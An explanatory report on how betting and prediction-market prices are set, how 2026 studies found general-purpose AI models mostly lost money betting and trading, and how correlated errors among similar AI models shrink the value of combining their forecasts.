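# What happens to a betting edge when many bettors use similar AI models

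## What an edge is and how different markets set their prices

An edge is the profit that a bettor or trader can expect per unit staked, after paying the market's charges. It comes from having a better forecast than the one built into the price, whether the bet is on a baseball game, an election or a company's shares. Better forecasts usually take time, data and expertise, which limits how many people hold any one of them. If many bettors use similar AI models, a lot of them may hold nearly the same forecast at the same moment. The effect on the edge depends on how the market sets its price and on who has to pay the winners.

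### Reading odds

Decimal odds give the total that a winning $1 bet returns, including the original dollar. If an outcome has a true chance of 50% and the odds are 2.10, a $1 bet returns $2.10 half the time and nothing otherwise. The average return is $1.05, so the edge is 5 cents per dollar. At odds of 1.91, a bettor with the same forecast gets back 95.5 cents on average, a loss of 4.5 cents.

If p is the true chance of winning and D is the decimal odds, the edge is pD − 1. Karl Whelan (2026) explains in *Basics of Betting Markets*, a University College Dublin lecture, that a bettor therefore profits over time only by winning more often than the break-even rate of 1/D, known as the implied probability of the odds. The implied probability is 47.6% for odds of 2.10 and 52.4% for odds of 1.91. In practice, bettors have to estimate p because they can't look it up.

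A bookmaker's implied probabilities for all possible results add up to more than 100%, and the excess is the bookmaker margin. Whelan gives the example of a baseball game with odds of 2.04 on the Toronto Blue Jays and 1.82 on the Baltimore Orioles. The implied probabilities are 49% and 55%, which add up to about 104%, so the margin is about 4%. Dividing each probability by the total gives 47% and 53%, a rough estimate of the teams' chances with the margin removed. Whelan calls the total the overround and instead uses "margin" for the share of each stake that the bookmaker expects to keep, which is slightly smaller (3.8% in this game).

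The division assumes that the margin falls evenly on both teams, so it overstates the outsider's chance in the many betting markets where bets on outsiders lose more than bets on favourites. This pattern is known as the favourite-longshot bias.

### Who sets the price and who pays the winner

A bookmaker quotes odds and pays winners out of its own money. Bettors keep the odds they took, even if the odds later change. Bookmakers do not always adjust the odds until both sides attract equal money, which would let them profit whoever wins. In *Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets?*, Levitt (2004) examined about 20,000 bets on American football and found that in almost half of the games at least two-thirds of the bets fell on one side. The bookmaker left the imbalance alone because it forecast games better than its customers did and made more money by taking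 positions against them. Many popular accounts, and some academic ones, still describe bookmakers as brokers who balance the money on each side, and Whelan collects evidence against this description in *The Book Balancing Myth* (2026).

Some bookmakers change their odds constantly. *New Entry and Strategic Group Emergence in the soccer betting market* compares Ladbrokes, a traditional British chain, with SBOBet, an online bookmaker that accepts large bets from professionals, across six European football leagues in the 2012/13 season. SBOBet changed its odds far more often, and its changes helped predict later changes at Ladbrokes, while Ladbrokes' changes did not help predict SBOBet's. The paper classes SBOBet as a book balancer. Whelan (2026), in *Information and Market Structure*, instead describes low-margin bookmakers of this type as following the bets of known winners, because those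 bets are evidence that the odds are wrong. The odds data are consistent with both explanations. The result is much the same for a bettor with a good forecast, since the odds worsen soon after informed bettors place their bets and the retail bookmakers follow.

In a parimutuel pool, the traditional arrangement at American racetracks, the betting public determines the odds, with nobody quoting a price (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2010, *Noise, Information, and the Favorite-Longshot Bias in Parimutuel Predictions*). Every stake goes into one pot, the operator keeps a fixed share (the takeout), and the winners divide the rest. *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets and the Favourite-Longshot Bias* (Whelan, 2026) works through a $1,000 pool with a 10% takeout, which leaves $900. Each winning dollar returns $2 if bettors put $450 on the winning horse, but only $1.50 if they put $600 on it. The winners' profits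 come from the losers' stakes, and the operator earns its takeout whichever horse wins.

A bettor in a pool doesn't know the final odds when placing the bet. Operators display provisional odds, sometimes updating them every 30 or 45 seconds, but heavy late betting can still change them. Whelan repeats the economist Richard Quandt's observation that if everyone else backed the same horse, a tiny bet on any other horse would stand to win the whole pot.

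An exchange lets customers bet against each other at prices they choose. One customer, the maker, posts an offer, and another, the taker, accepts it. The list of waiting offers is the order book. The loser pays the winner, and the exchange collects a fee. *Betting Exchanges and Prediction Markets* (Whelan, 2026) reproduces a screen from the betting exchange Betfair a few hours before England played Serbia in November 2025. The implied probabilities of the best available odds added up to 100.8%, or about 101.6% after Betfair's 2% commission on winnings. Bookmakers' margins on the same match ranged from 4.7% to 8.5%.

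Prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket have the same structure but quote prices in cents. A contract at 25 cents pays a dollar if the event happens, so the buyer puts up 25 cents and the seller puts up 75, which is equivalent to decimal odds of 4. Kalshi's fee for a contract at price q is 0.07 × q × (1 − q), or 1.3 cents here. A trader who correctly estimates the chance at 28% therefore keeps about 1.7 cents of the 3-cent gap, an edge of nearly 7% on the 25 cents, compared with 12% before fees.

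Polymarket first used an automated market maker, a formula that quotes prices to every trader, and later moved to an order book, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) puts trading in the winner market for the 2024 US presidential election at more than $500 million on Kalshi and about $3.7 billion on Polymarket.

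Liu, Donovan and Popov (2024), in *A Comparison between Financial and Gambling Markets*, find that the betting exchange Betfair resembles stock and futures exchanges in most of the ways that matter for trading. Unlike a share, however, a bet settles on a known date and reveals who was right, which matters to anyone trying to measure an edge.

### Why prices move against good forecasts

Price impact is how far a trade moves the price against the person making it. It is easiest to see in the parimutuel pool. Suppose the $1,000 pool holds $300 on a horse whose true chance of winning is 40%. The odds are 900/300, or 3.00, and the edge looks like 20%. A bettor who adds $50 raises the pool to $1,050, of which $945 goes to the winners, and the odds fall to 2.70. The edge is now 8%, for an expected profit of $4. A bettor who instead adds $100 pushes the odds down to 2.475 and expects to lose $1,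 even though the 40% forecast is correct.

On an exchange the same thing happens in steps. In the England match €15,759 was available at odds of 1.29, and a bettor who wanted more than that had to accept worse odds for the remainder or post an offer and wait. A bet of a given size moves the price less when the order book is deeper. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) cites work by Tsang and Yang on Polymarket's 2024 presidential market, where the standard measure of price impact fell roughly tenfold as the market matured. A bettor with a good forecast could then make far more money before their own bets moved the price enough to remove the edge.

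Price-setters have a reason to change their prices because they lose money when they deal with people who know more, a loss called adverse selection. Consider a market maker, a trader who continuously offers to buy and to sell and hopes to earn the gap between the two prices. Suppose it values a contract at 50 cents, buys at 49 and sells at 51. On nine contracts its valuation is right and it earns a cent each. On the tenth, the customer knows the contract is worth 60 cents and buys at 51, so the market maker loses 9 cents, which wipes out its profit on the other nine. To limit such losses, it can widen the gap, raise its price as soon as somebody buys, or refuse the customer.

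Bookmakers face the same problem with informed customers. In a working paper on insider betting, Whelan finds that customers with inside information lower the odds offered to everyone, and that with realistic beliefs the market collapses once their share rises above a low level. In New Jersey, the bookmaker Prime Sports accepts professionals on the same terms as anyone else. Edelstein (2025) reports in *Massachusetts May Tell Bettors Why They're Limited, And I Don't Care* that it kept 1.78% of stakes in 2023, lost 1.16% in 2024 and kept 1.16% in the first eleven months or so of 2025. Whelan puts the share kept on ordinary single bets across New Jersey at 4.7%. Edelstein attributes the difference to the professionals, though a bookmaker that courts them usually charges a lower margin anyway. Most retail bookmakers avoid the problem by cutting the stakes of customers who look informed.

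Price-setters are sometimes at least as well informed as the bettors they trade with. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) covers about twenty-four hours of trading in Polymarket's five-minute contracts on the price of Bitcoin. Makers, the traders who offer prices, gained $45,300, while retail traders lost $66,700. More than 90% of the regular makers' profit came from holding the winning side at settlement, and very little came from buying and selling beforehand. This is only one type of contract on one day, but it suggests that makers may also be forecasting the outcome.

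Bets move the odds until an event starts, and the last odds offered are called the closing line. Bettors commonly treat the closing line as the best available estimate of the true chances, and the evidence mostly supports them. In the Ladbrokes and SBOBet data, closing odds at both companies predicted results better than odds from 24 hours earlier. But *Inefficient Forecasts at the Sportsbook*, which tracked the odds on 3,681 Major League Baseball games, found that for weekend day games the odds at the start were significantly worse forecasts than the odds 90 minutes before.

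Closing line value is how much better a bettor's odds were than the closing line. Many bettors treat it as proof of skill because it shows up much sooner than profit does, but it has to be large enough to cover the bookmaker's margin. Suppose both sides of an even contest close at 1.91. A bettor who took 2.00 earlier has a closing line value of 4.7% but an edge of zero. Whelan, in *The Truth about Closing Line Value*, tested this on 3,670 professional basketball games, sorting bookmakers' earlier odds into ten groups by how far they beat the close. The second-best group beat it by 5% on average, but betting at those odds made a profit of only 0.2%. Only the top group gave a substantial profit, 11.4%.

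### How much to bet

A bettor with a real edge can still lose money by staking too much. The usual guide to stake size is a rule that John Kelly, a mathematician at AT&T, published in 1956. It picks the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which makes the bankroll grow fastest over a long run of bets. *The Kelly Criterion* (Whelan, 2026) gives the share of the bankroll to stake as (pD − 1)/(D − 1), where p is the probability of winning and D is the decimal odds. This is the edge divided by the profit on a winning dollar.

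For the bet at 2.10 with a 50% chance, this gives 0.05/1.10, or about 4.5%, which is $45 from a bankroll of $1,000. A bettor who stakes that share every time, and wins fifty bets and loses fifty, ends with about $1,120. If the bettor mistakenly believes the chance is 55%, the same formula gives 14%, and fifty wins and fifty losses reduce the $1,000 to about $680, even though the true edge is still 5%. Paul Samuelson objected that Kelly's rule is ideal only for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. Some bettors stake a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. The rule also treats the odds as fixed, so it needs correcting where the stake moves them.

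### When other people have the same forecast

In 1980 the economists Sandy Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that prices cannot contain all available information if information is costly to gather, because nobody would then have a reason to gather it. Prices have to stay wrong by enough to cover that cost. Whelan uses this argument to explain why professional bettors keep finding small edges even in busy markets. The argument doesn't show how many people can make enough from the remaining mistakes to cover their costs.

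A forecast is worth money only while the price doesn't yet reflect it, so its value depends on who else has it. In a betting pool, ten $10 bets on a horse move its odds as far as one $100 bet. In markets where people sell forecasts, the odds can change within seconds. In *Cats, Mice, Handicappers, Touts, And Sportsbooks* (Edelstein, 2025), Adam Levitan, whose company Establish the Run sells picks on individual players' statistics, says subscribers once had 10 to 30 seconds to bet before the odds changed and now have between one and ten.

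Those subscribers know they are sharing a forecast, but people who put the same question to similar AI models may not realize that they are too. Their bets can move the price until the edge shrinks or disappears. When the shared forecast is wrong, they can all lose at the same time. The bookmaker or exchange they use can also restrict their access by limiting their stakes or changing its trading rules.

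## How well AI models bet and trade today

Similar AI models can compete away an edge only if their forecasts have one. Several research groups tested whether they do in 2026 by letting general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini bet or trade at real prices. Most lost money, and the few profits were no larger than luck or a very simple betting rule could produce. Systems built on the same kinds of model did much better in contests where forecasters compete with each other without paying a bookmaker.

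### A simulated football season

In *KellyBench* (2026), Grady, Parker and colleagues at General Reasoning, a London AI start-up, gave AI models a simulated bankroll and had them bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season, one matchday at a time. Each model had match results and player statistics from earlier seasons, and could write and run code to build a forecasting system. It could bet on the result of a match or on whether there would be more or fewer than 2.5 goals. It had no internet access and had to place at least one bet per matchday, though a penny was enough. The odds came from real bookmakers shortly before kick-off, with a margin of about 5.3%.

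Five models each played the season five times. The table gives the change in bankroll, which differs from the edge because a model's bets over the season can add up to many times its bankroll or only a small part of it.

| Model | Average | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
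| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost everything. Bad staking explains part of this. In one run Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for Kelly stakes, never used it, and finished by accidentally betting 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton.

The main problem was that, on the bets they placed, all five models gave less accurate probabilities than those implied by the odds. Newly promoted teams were a common weakness. Luton had last played in the top division in 1992, so the Premier League data contained none of their matches. In 22 of the 25 runs, the model had no general method for such teams. One GLM-5 run stopped betting on Luton but kept betting on the other two promoted clubs.

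Grady and colleagues also gave people a week to build a model. One person with two years' experience of football modelling tested about 260 variables, kept fewer than ten, and made 5.1% on 39 bets. The profit could easily have been luck, since the person's own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money on those bets. A deep-learning researcher new to betting lost 4.3%. The Dixon-Coles model, a statistical method from 1997, lost 15.4%, which was better than three of the five AI models.

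The season had finished before the developers trained these models, so some of them may have remembered results. In one run GPT-5.4 recalled that Manchester City had won 3–0 at Burnley but still followed its statistical model. Memory should have helped, which makes the losses more striking. But this was a single season in a very competitive market, and the instructions seem to matter. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 the experts' checklist for judging a betting strategy, its average loss over three runs was only 0.7%.

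Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) covered an earlier version of the study, which included eight systems. Grady and colleagues later dropped three of them from the main results because they couldn't reliably complete a season. Arcee's Trinity model placed no bets in two of its three runs. These failures came from trouble operating the software, so they are weak evidence about forecasting ability.

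### The 2026 World Cup

Two other groups tested newer models on matches that had not yet happened, so the models could not have memorized the results. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok through their consumer apps, with web search on. About 24 hours before each of the 104 matches, each assistant gave its probabilities and could bet up to $100 of virtual money.

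None of the assistants forecast more accurately than the odds. The best assistant had a Brier score of 0.471, compared with 0.469 for the odds. The score adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower is better.

The betting results varied much more. Claude lost 18.1% of the money it staked, while Gemini made 3.7%, ChatGPT 8.0% and Grok 10.3%. However, betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have made $1,041, or 10% of the money staked, because favourites won more often than their odds implied. Grok backed the favourite in all but five of its 104 bets, so its profit probably also came from favourites winning so often. Claude bet against the favourite 58% of the time and lost 24% of the money it staked on those bets.

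*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with the closing line, calculated from the odds of 15 to 25 bookmakers per match. Two hours before kick-off, with web search, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.497 and the closing line 0.498, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. The other six models scored worse than the closing line. The market's score differs from the one in the other World Cup test, even though both studies used the same matches, so each model's score is only comparable with the market score from its own study.

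Some of the models' accuracy may come from the betting market. In forecasts made a day before the match, web search improved the average score from 0.535 to 0.512 and made the models far more likely to mention betting odds in their explanations. A bettor can't profit from a forecast that repeats the price. But copying isn't the only explanation. In the test by Ding and colleagues, Gemini's probabilities followed the odds closely even though it mentioned them in just 12% of its forecasts.

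### Trading with real money

Simulated bets always go through at the quoted price, but real ones may not. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Arcada Labs, gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices for a fixed list of 29 series of markets. It could search the web, keep notes and trade, with no more than 15% of its account in any one market.

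All six models lost money. GLM-4.7 lost 16.0%, Grok 4.20 lost 20.0%, GPT-5.2 lost 20.5%, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 25.9%, Gemini 3 Pro lost 30.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast lost 30.8%. Their combined bankroll fell from $60,000 to about $45,600.

Weather contracts, such as those on the day's highest temperature in New York, made up 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions, so the test mostly measured how well models with a basic search tool forecast the weather. Models whose first trade in a market was more often right tended to do better, but models that did more research did not.

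A short trading record can be misleading. Grok 4.20's account was up 15.5% on 6 February, after 17 days of correct forecasts. Five days later it lost 9% in one session when several related positions settled against it, and it ended the test down 20%. Grok won 52% of its settled positions, but that was not enough to make up for the prices it paid and its losses on other trades.

From 9 February, the same models also traded real money on Polymarket, where they could choose their own markets. They lost 1.1% of their accounts on average. But they made only 481 trades, compared with 2,916 on Kalshi over a longer period, and one model never traded. The smaller losses could reflect better choices, better prices or less betting.

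Zhang and colleagues had only three days of results for newer models, using simulated money and assuming that every order would be filled. GPT-5.4 gained 1.2% on Kalshi from five trades, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.1% on Polymarket. Neither result is good evidence of the model's ability. Developers have since replaced all the models in the real-money test, and the newest models with complete results in the World Cup tests date from May 2026. Current models may therefore trade better than the losses suggest.

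### Forecasting contests

AI has improved quickly in contests that score probability forecasts without any betting. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best bots on the same questions about real events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. Two equally good teams would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time, so this is effectively a tie. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Older findings that professionals clearly beat bots are out of date, though four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual bot.

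The Metaculus Cup is an open contest for people and machines. In the spring 2026 contest, people took the top two places and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot led the summer contest on 20 August. According to the news agency AFP, AI systems held the top two places when that contest ended in September, the first time an AI had won. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

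Luck has a large effect on these rankings. A contest has about fifty questions, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. The Preseen bot that came third in spring was in 40th place partway through the summer.

The leading bots usually run a general-purpose model through a long research process, with prompts and tools designed for forecasting. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimated in November that general-purpose models were about six months behind these specialised systems. A quick prediction from an ordinary chatbot may therefore be much weaker than the contest results suggest.

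### Why matching experts is not enough

A forecasting contest compares forecasters with each other, whereas a bettor has to beat a price that already combines many people's forecasts, and by enough to cover the charges.

A bettor who correctly forecasts a 50% chance still loses money on average at odds of 1.91. With the 5.3% margin in the Premier League simulation, a bet on an outcome the market estimates at 50% is profitable on average only if the true chance is above 52.7%. On Kalshi, the fee raises the break-even chance for a 50-cent contract to 51.75%, and a trader who accepts someone else's offer usually also pays part of the gap between the buying and selling prices.

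Log loss makes it possible to measure how much better a forecast has to be. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that happened, averaged over many events, so lower is better. Imagine a bettor who spreads the whole bankroll across every possible result of each match, in proportion to the forecast probabilities. With an evenly spread margin m, the expected growth in the logarithm of the bankroll per match is:

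growth = market's log loss − bettor's log loss − ln(1 + m)

In Schröder and colleagues' World Cup test, Gemini's log loss was 0.842, slightly better than the closing line's 0.844. With a 5.3% margin, the bankroll's log growth is 0.002 − 0.052, or −0.050, a loss of about 5% per match. Even with a 2% margin, Gemini's advantage would need to be about ten times larger to break even.

Real bettors choose only the bets where their forecast is most favourable compared with the odds, so they can make money without being more accurate than the market overall. But a large disagreement with the odds may mean that the model has missed something. In the simulated Premier League season, models chose bets on which the odds were more accurate than their own forecasts. Bettors need a model that is right when it disagrees with the market, which a contest score doesn't measure directly.

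### Profit claims from companies that sell forecasts

Preseen's founder told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch, another forecasting company, said it was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes both claims, and suggests that a bot could make money without forecasting better than the best people because it can bet on hundreds of markets every week. A person might need several hours to find and research one mispriced market where they can bet only a few thousand dollars.

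That explanation is plausible, but the figures come from companies that sell forecasts, and Astral Codex Ten gives no trading records to support them. Founders whose bots lost money also have less reason to talk about it. Even if the Kalshi profit is real, customers may not be able to match it. The founder said it couldn't be repeated, because the AI had already taken the easy money and people with similar AIs were now competing for the rest.

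Short betting records are weak evidence of an edge, even when reported honestly. For equal bets at odds of around 2.00, the standard error of the average profit per dollar is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of bets. After 100 bets it is 10 percentage points, so a bettor with no edge will often appear to have one of 5% or more. It takes about 1,600 bets for a true edge of 5% to be two standard errors above zero. ChatGPT's 8% profit at the World Cup came from 55 bets. A convincing record would include the time, odds and stake of every bet, and enough bets to make luck an unlikely explanation.

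### What bettors use AI for

Many uses of AI in betting go beyond asking a chatbot who will win. Bettors can use a coding assistant to collect past results and build a statistical model, as the AI models did in the Premier League simulation. A faulty test can make a bad strategy look profitable. In seven of the 25 runs, information about the results the model was predicting leaked into its tests or predictions.

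Software can also compare odds across bookmakers, which doesn't require a language model or even an original forecast. If most bookmakers' odds imply a 50% chance of an outcome once their margin is removed, and one bookmaker offers 2.06, a bet there has an estimated edge of 3%. Other people running similar software will see the same odds at the same time. Arbitrage bots similarly look for price differences on prediction markets.

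Language models are useful for reading injury reports and team news, but bettors may not be able to act on it fast enough. Schröder and colleagues found that forecasts made two hours before kick-off were only slightly better than forecasts made a day before. FutureSearch's system took five minutes to answer a question when Alexander tried it. That is too slow for markets where odds change within seconds of a tip, so this kind of research is more useful in markets that fewer people watch.

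AI agents can also place the bets themselves. In the real-money test, though, Kalshi often rejected their orders because nobody was offering to trade at that price. In the Premier League simulation, models failed to use the betting tools correctly in 13 of the 25 runs.

The number of people who share a forecast depends on its source. Anyone can ask a consumer chatbot, and the four assistants that forecast the World Cup chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches. A subscription pick service gives all its customers the same forecast, but it knows how many it has and can limit the number. Companies such as FutureSearch are in between, since they answer individual questions for a fee and different customers may ask about the same event.

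Professional teams usually have the least in common with other bettors, because they can collect their own data and keep their models private. Their forecasts can still be similar if they use the same public statistics or ask the same coding assistant to build their models.

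## How alike the forecasts of different AI models are

In most tests so far, AI models from different companies made many of the same mistakes, and copies of a single model shared even more of them. A bettor who asks three models the same question is therefore probably getting fewer than three independent opinions. Combining forecasts adds little when the forecasters make the same mistakes, and a simple formula gives the size of the gain.

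### What a crowd of similar forecasters is worth

Error correlation measures how much two forecasters tend to be wrong on the same questions, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Averaging forecasts cancels the errors each forecaster makes separately but keeps the errors they share.

Suppose N forecasters have errors with the same variance, σ², and every pair has the same error correlation, ρ. The variance of their summed errors is made up of N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

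variance of the average error = σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

For n independent forecasters, the variance of the average would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of forecasters, which is how many independent forecasters the group is worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The denominator equals (1 − ρ) + Nρ, which is at least Nρ, so the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

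| Error correlation | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.98 | 5 |
| 0.40 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.50 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.43 | 1.43 |

At a correlation of 0.70, the typical error of a thousand forecasters' average is only 16% smaller than that of one forecaster.

The formula comes from survey sampling. It assumes that all pairs of forecasters are equally alike, and it leaves out any bias that is the same on every question. If all the forecasters put every probability 10 points too high, their average will also be 10 points too high.

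The effective number also measures how much independent information the agents have, not how much money they can bet. A thousand agents with an effective number of 1.43 still have a thousand bankrolls, and they can move a price as far as a thousand people who reached the same view independently.

### Markets made of copies

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tests the formula in small markets of AI agents. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, traded on questions with one right and one wrong answer. Each agent started with $100 and carried its balance from one question to the next over 50 questions. The agents traded on each question for three rounds, in random order, and each saw the current price before it acted.

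An automated market maker raised the price after every purchase. An agent bought only if its stated confidence was higher than the price, and it spent a share of its wealth equal to the difference. With the price at 50 cents, an agent that had $100 and was 95% confident would spend $45 and push the price to about 68 cents.

The agents' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten agents provided about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. The market's favoured answer was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent working alone. The difference is within the margin of error, and the market showed no gain from the other nine agents. Adding more copies didn't help either. Accuracy stayed between 66.0% and 69.6% in markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents, and the effective number of independent forecasters stayed between 1.41 and 1.48.

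The agents could have become alike by watching the same price, but errors were also correlated when Begin and colleagues had four small models from different developers answer on their own, without a market. Copies of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. The average between different models was 0.40.

These were small models, and none of the experiments used one with more than 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, which may make models look more alike than they would on other subjects. The questions also had settled answers, whereas bettors forecast events that haven't happened yet.

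### Models from different companies

Larger studies have found the same overlap among bigger models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard from the company Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance.

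On the Stanford leaderboard, more accurate models agreed more often, and accuracy mattered much more than having the same developer. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models of average accuracy agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong, and two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate agreed about 74% of the time. Having the same developer added only 2 percentage points. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) also reports that more capable models make more similar trading decisions.

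In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their average error correlation was 0.46 on a mix of general tests and 0.38 on a harder one, close to the 0.40 that Begin and colleagues found between small models. Models from the same company were only slightly more alike than models from different companies.

Chen also found that pairwise correlations understate how often every model fails at once. In a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models in a larger group got the same 17 wrong, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1%. (An error in the answer key would have the same effect as a mistake that all the models share.)

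Forecasts of real events are harder to compare because luck affects the result. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 already settled Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro estimates that the three models together are worth about 1.3 independent forecasters, but the formula gives 1.2, and 1.3 is the limit however many such models are added.

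Spiro measures error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If two perfect forecasters give an event a 60% chance and it doesn't happen, both have an error of 0.60. Their errors always match, even though neither has made a mistake. Part of the 0.77 therefore reflects chance in how the events turned out.

The Metaculus community's forecasts allow a rough estimate of how much of the correlation comes from luck. After Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably memorized, the models' average squared error was 0.234 and the community's was 0.100. If all of the community's error was bad luck, luck would account for about 43% of the models' error and would produce a correlation of about 0.43 even between models with unrelated mistakes. The measured correlation on these questions was 0.78, so the models do seem to share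 mistakes or lack the same information.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, asked four Claude models and two Qwen models about 3,000 settled Polymarket questions, without web search. The correlation between the models' squared errors averaged 0.42 for events up to the end of 2024 and 0.62 for events from mid-2025 on, which the models were less likely to have seen in training. Most of the rise came from the Claude models, which gave similar, cautious probabilities. The higher figure is more relevant to bettors because they bet on events that haven't happened yet.

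### Where the likeness comes from

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models learn many of the same facts and misconceptions. Begin and colleagues think this explains most of the correlation of 0.40 between model families. Spiro found signs that models also pick up people's biases. The models overestimated the chance of events on largely the same topics as Metaculus forecasters had before ChatGPT's release. On technology questions, both were about 25 percentage points too high. But the comparison covers only five topics, and the pattern disappeared in questions settled after the release.

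Preference training makes copies of a model more likely to give the same answer. Developers show the model pairs of answers and train it to favour the one that people, or another model, preferred, which concentrates its answers on a few responses. Begin and colleagues compared models before and after this step. In Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the error correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version.

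A third comparison, using models from Princeton, showed a larger rise, from 0.18 to 0.64. However, the earlier version was right only 54% of the time, little better than guessing, and guesses are unrelated almost by definition. Preference training also raised the larger Tulu model's accuracy from 67.9% to 78.1%, so its copies became more accurate as well as more alike. All three experiments compared copies of one model, so they don't show that preference training makes models from different companies more alike.

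Users can make models' forecasts more alike through their prompts and tools. *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, a study described in the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), found that similar prompts led trading agents to behave alike. Prompts also seem able to make models' output more varied. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a claim that language models give much the same answers to creative prompts, and found that prompting reliably made the answers more varied.

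Two AI systems can have more in common than they appear to if they share tools. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026), the main trading agents came from four model families, but all four delegated their research to the same few models. GPT-5.5 handled about 60% of the recorded research steps, so the four agents may have been relying on very similar research notes.

Agents that share a news feed get the same information at the same time, including false information. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, showed the same fake headline to three recent models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and each sold its whole position without needing to copy the others. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, AI agents in Federal Reserve experiments followed the crowd less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. That offers little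 protection against agents making the same trades if their information comes from the same source.

Bookmaker odds and market prices are another common input. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) put market data in the models' prompts and found that most of their forecasts stayed close to the market's. Similarly, in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), giving models the average of professional analysts' forecasts of company earnings raised the share of model forecasts within the analysts' range from 41.1% to 59.5%, but made the model forecasts less accurate.

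When models copy the betting odds, their forecasts become alike but give nobody a reason to bet. It is therefore more useful for bettors to compare how far, and in which direction, each model's forecast differs from the price. At a price of 50 cents, forecasts of 48% and 52% favor opposite bets even though they are close, while forecasts of 55% and 70% both favor buying.

Some AI forecasts contain information that the price lacks. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that was less accurate than the price in busy markets, but the best combination of the two, which gave the system's forecasts about a third of the weight, was more accurate than either alone. But differing from the market isn't enough to make a forecast useful. *TimeSeek* (2026) compared ten AI forecasters with market prices, and Intellect-3, whose errors were least like the market's, forecast poorly even on the questions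 where the market was least certain.

### Agreeing on the answer and agreeing on the bet

Models can agree because they are all correct. Bettors who follow them then move the price towards the true chance, and those who bet after it has moved lose out most. In the World Cup test by Ding and colleagues, the four assistants' unanimous picks were right about twice as often as they were wrong. That is a good forecasting record, but the bookmaker's odds already favoured most of the same teams.

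When models share an error, people betting on their forecasts move the price away from the true probability. The price moves less when the models' errors differ. In the theoretical market of *Information Aggregation in Markets with Analysts, Experts, and Chatbots* (2024), traders' individual errors in reading a report cancel out, but an error in the report itself partly enters the price. Anyone with a better forecast can then profit by betting against the crowd.

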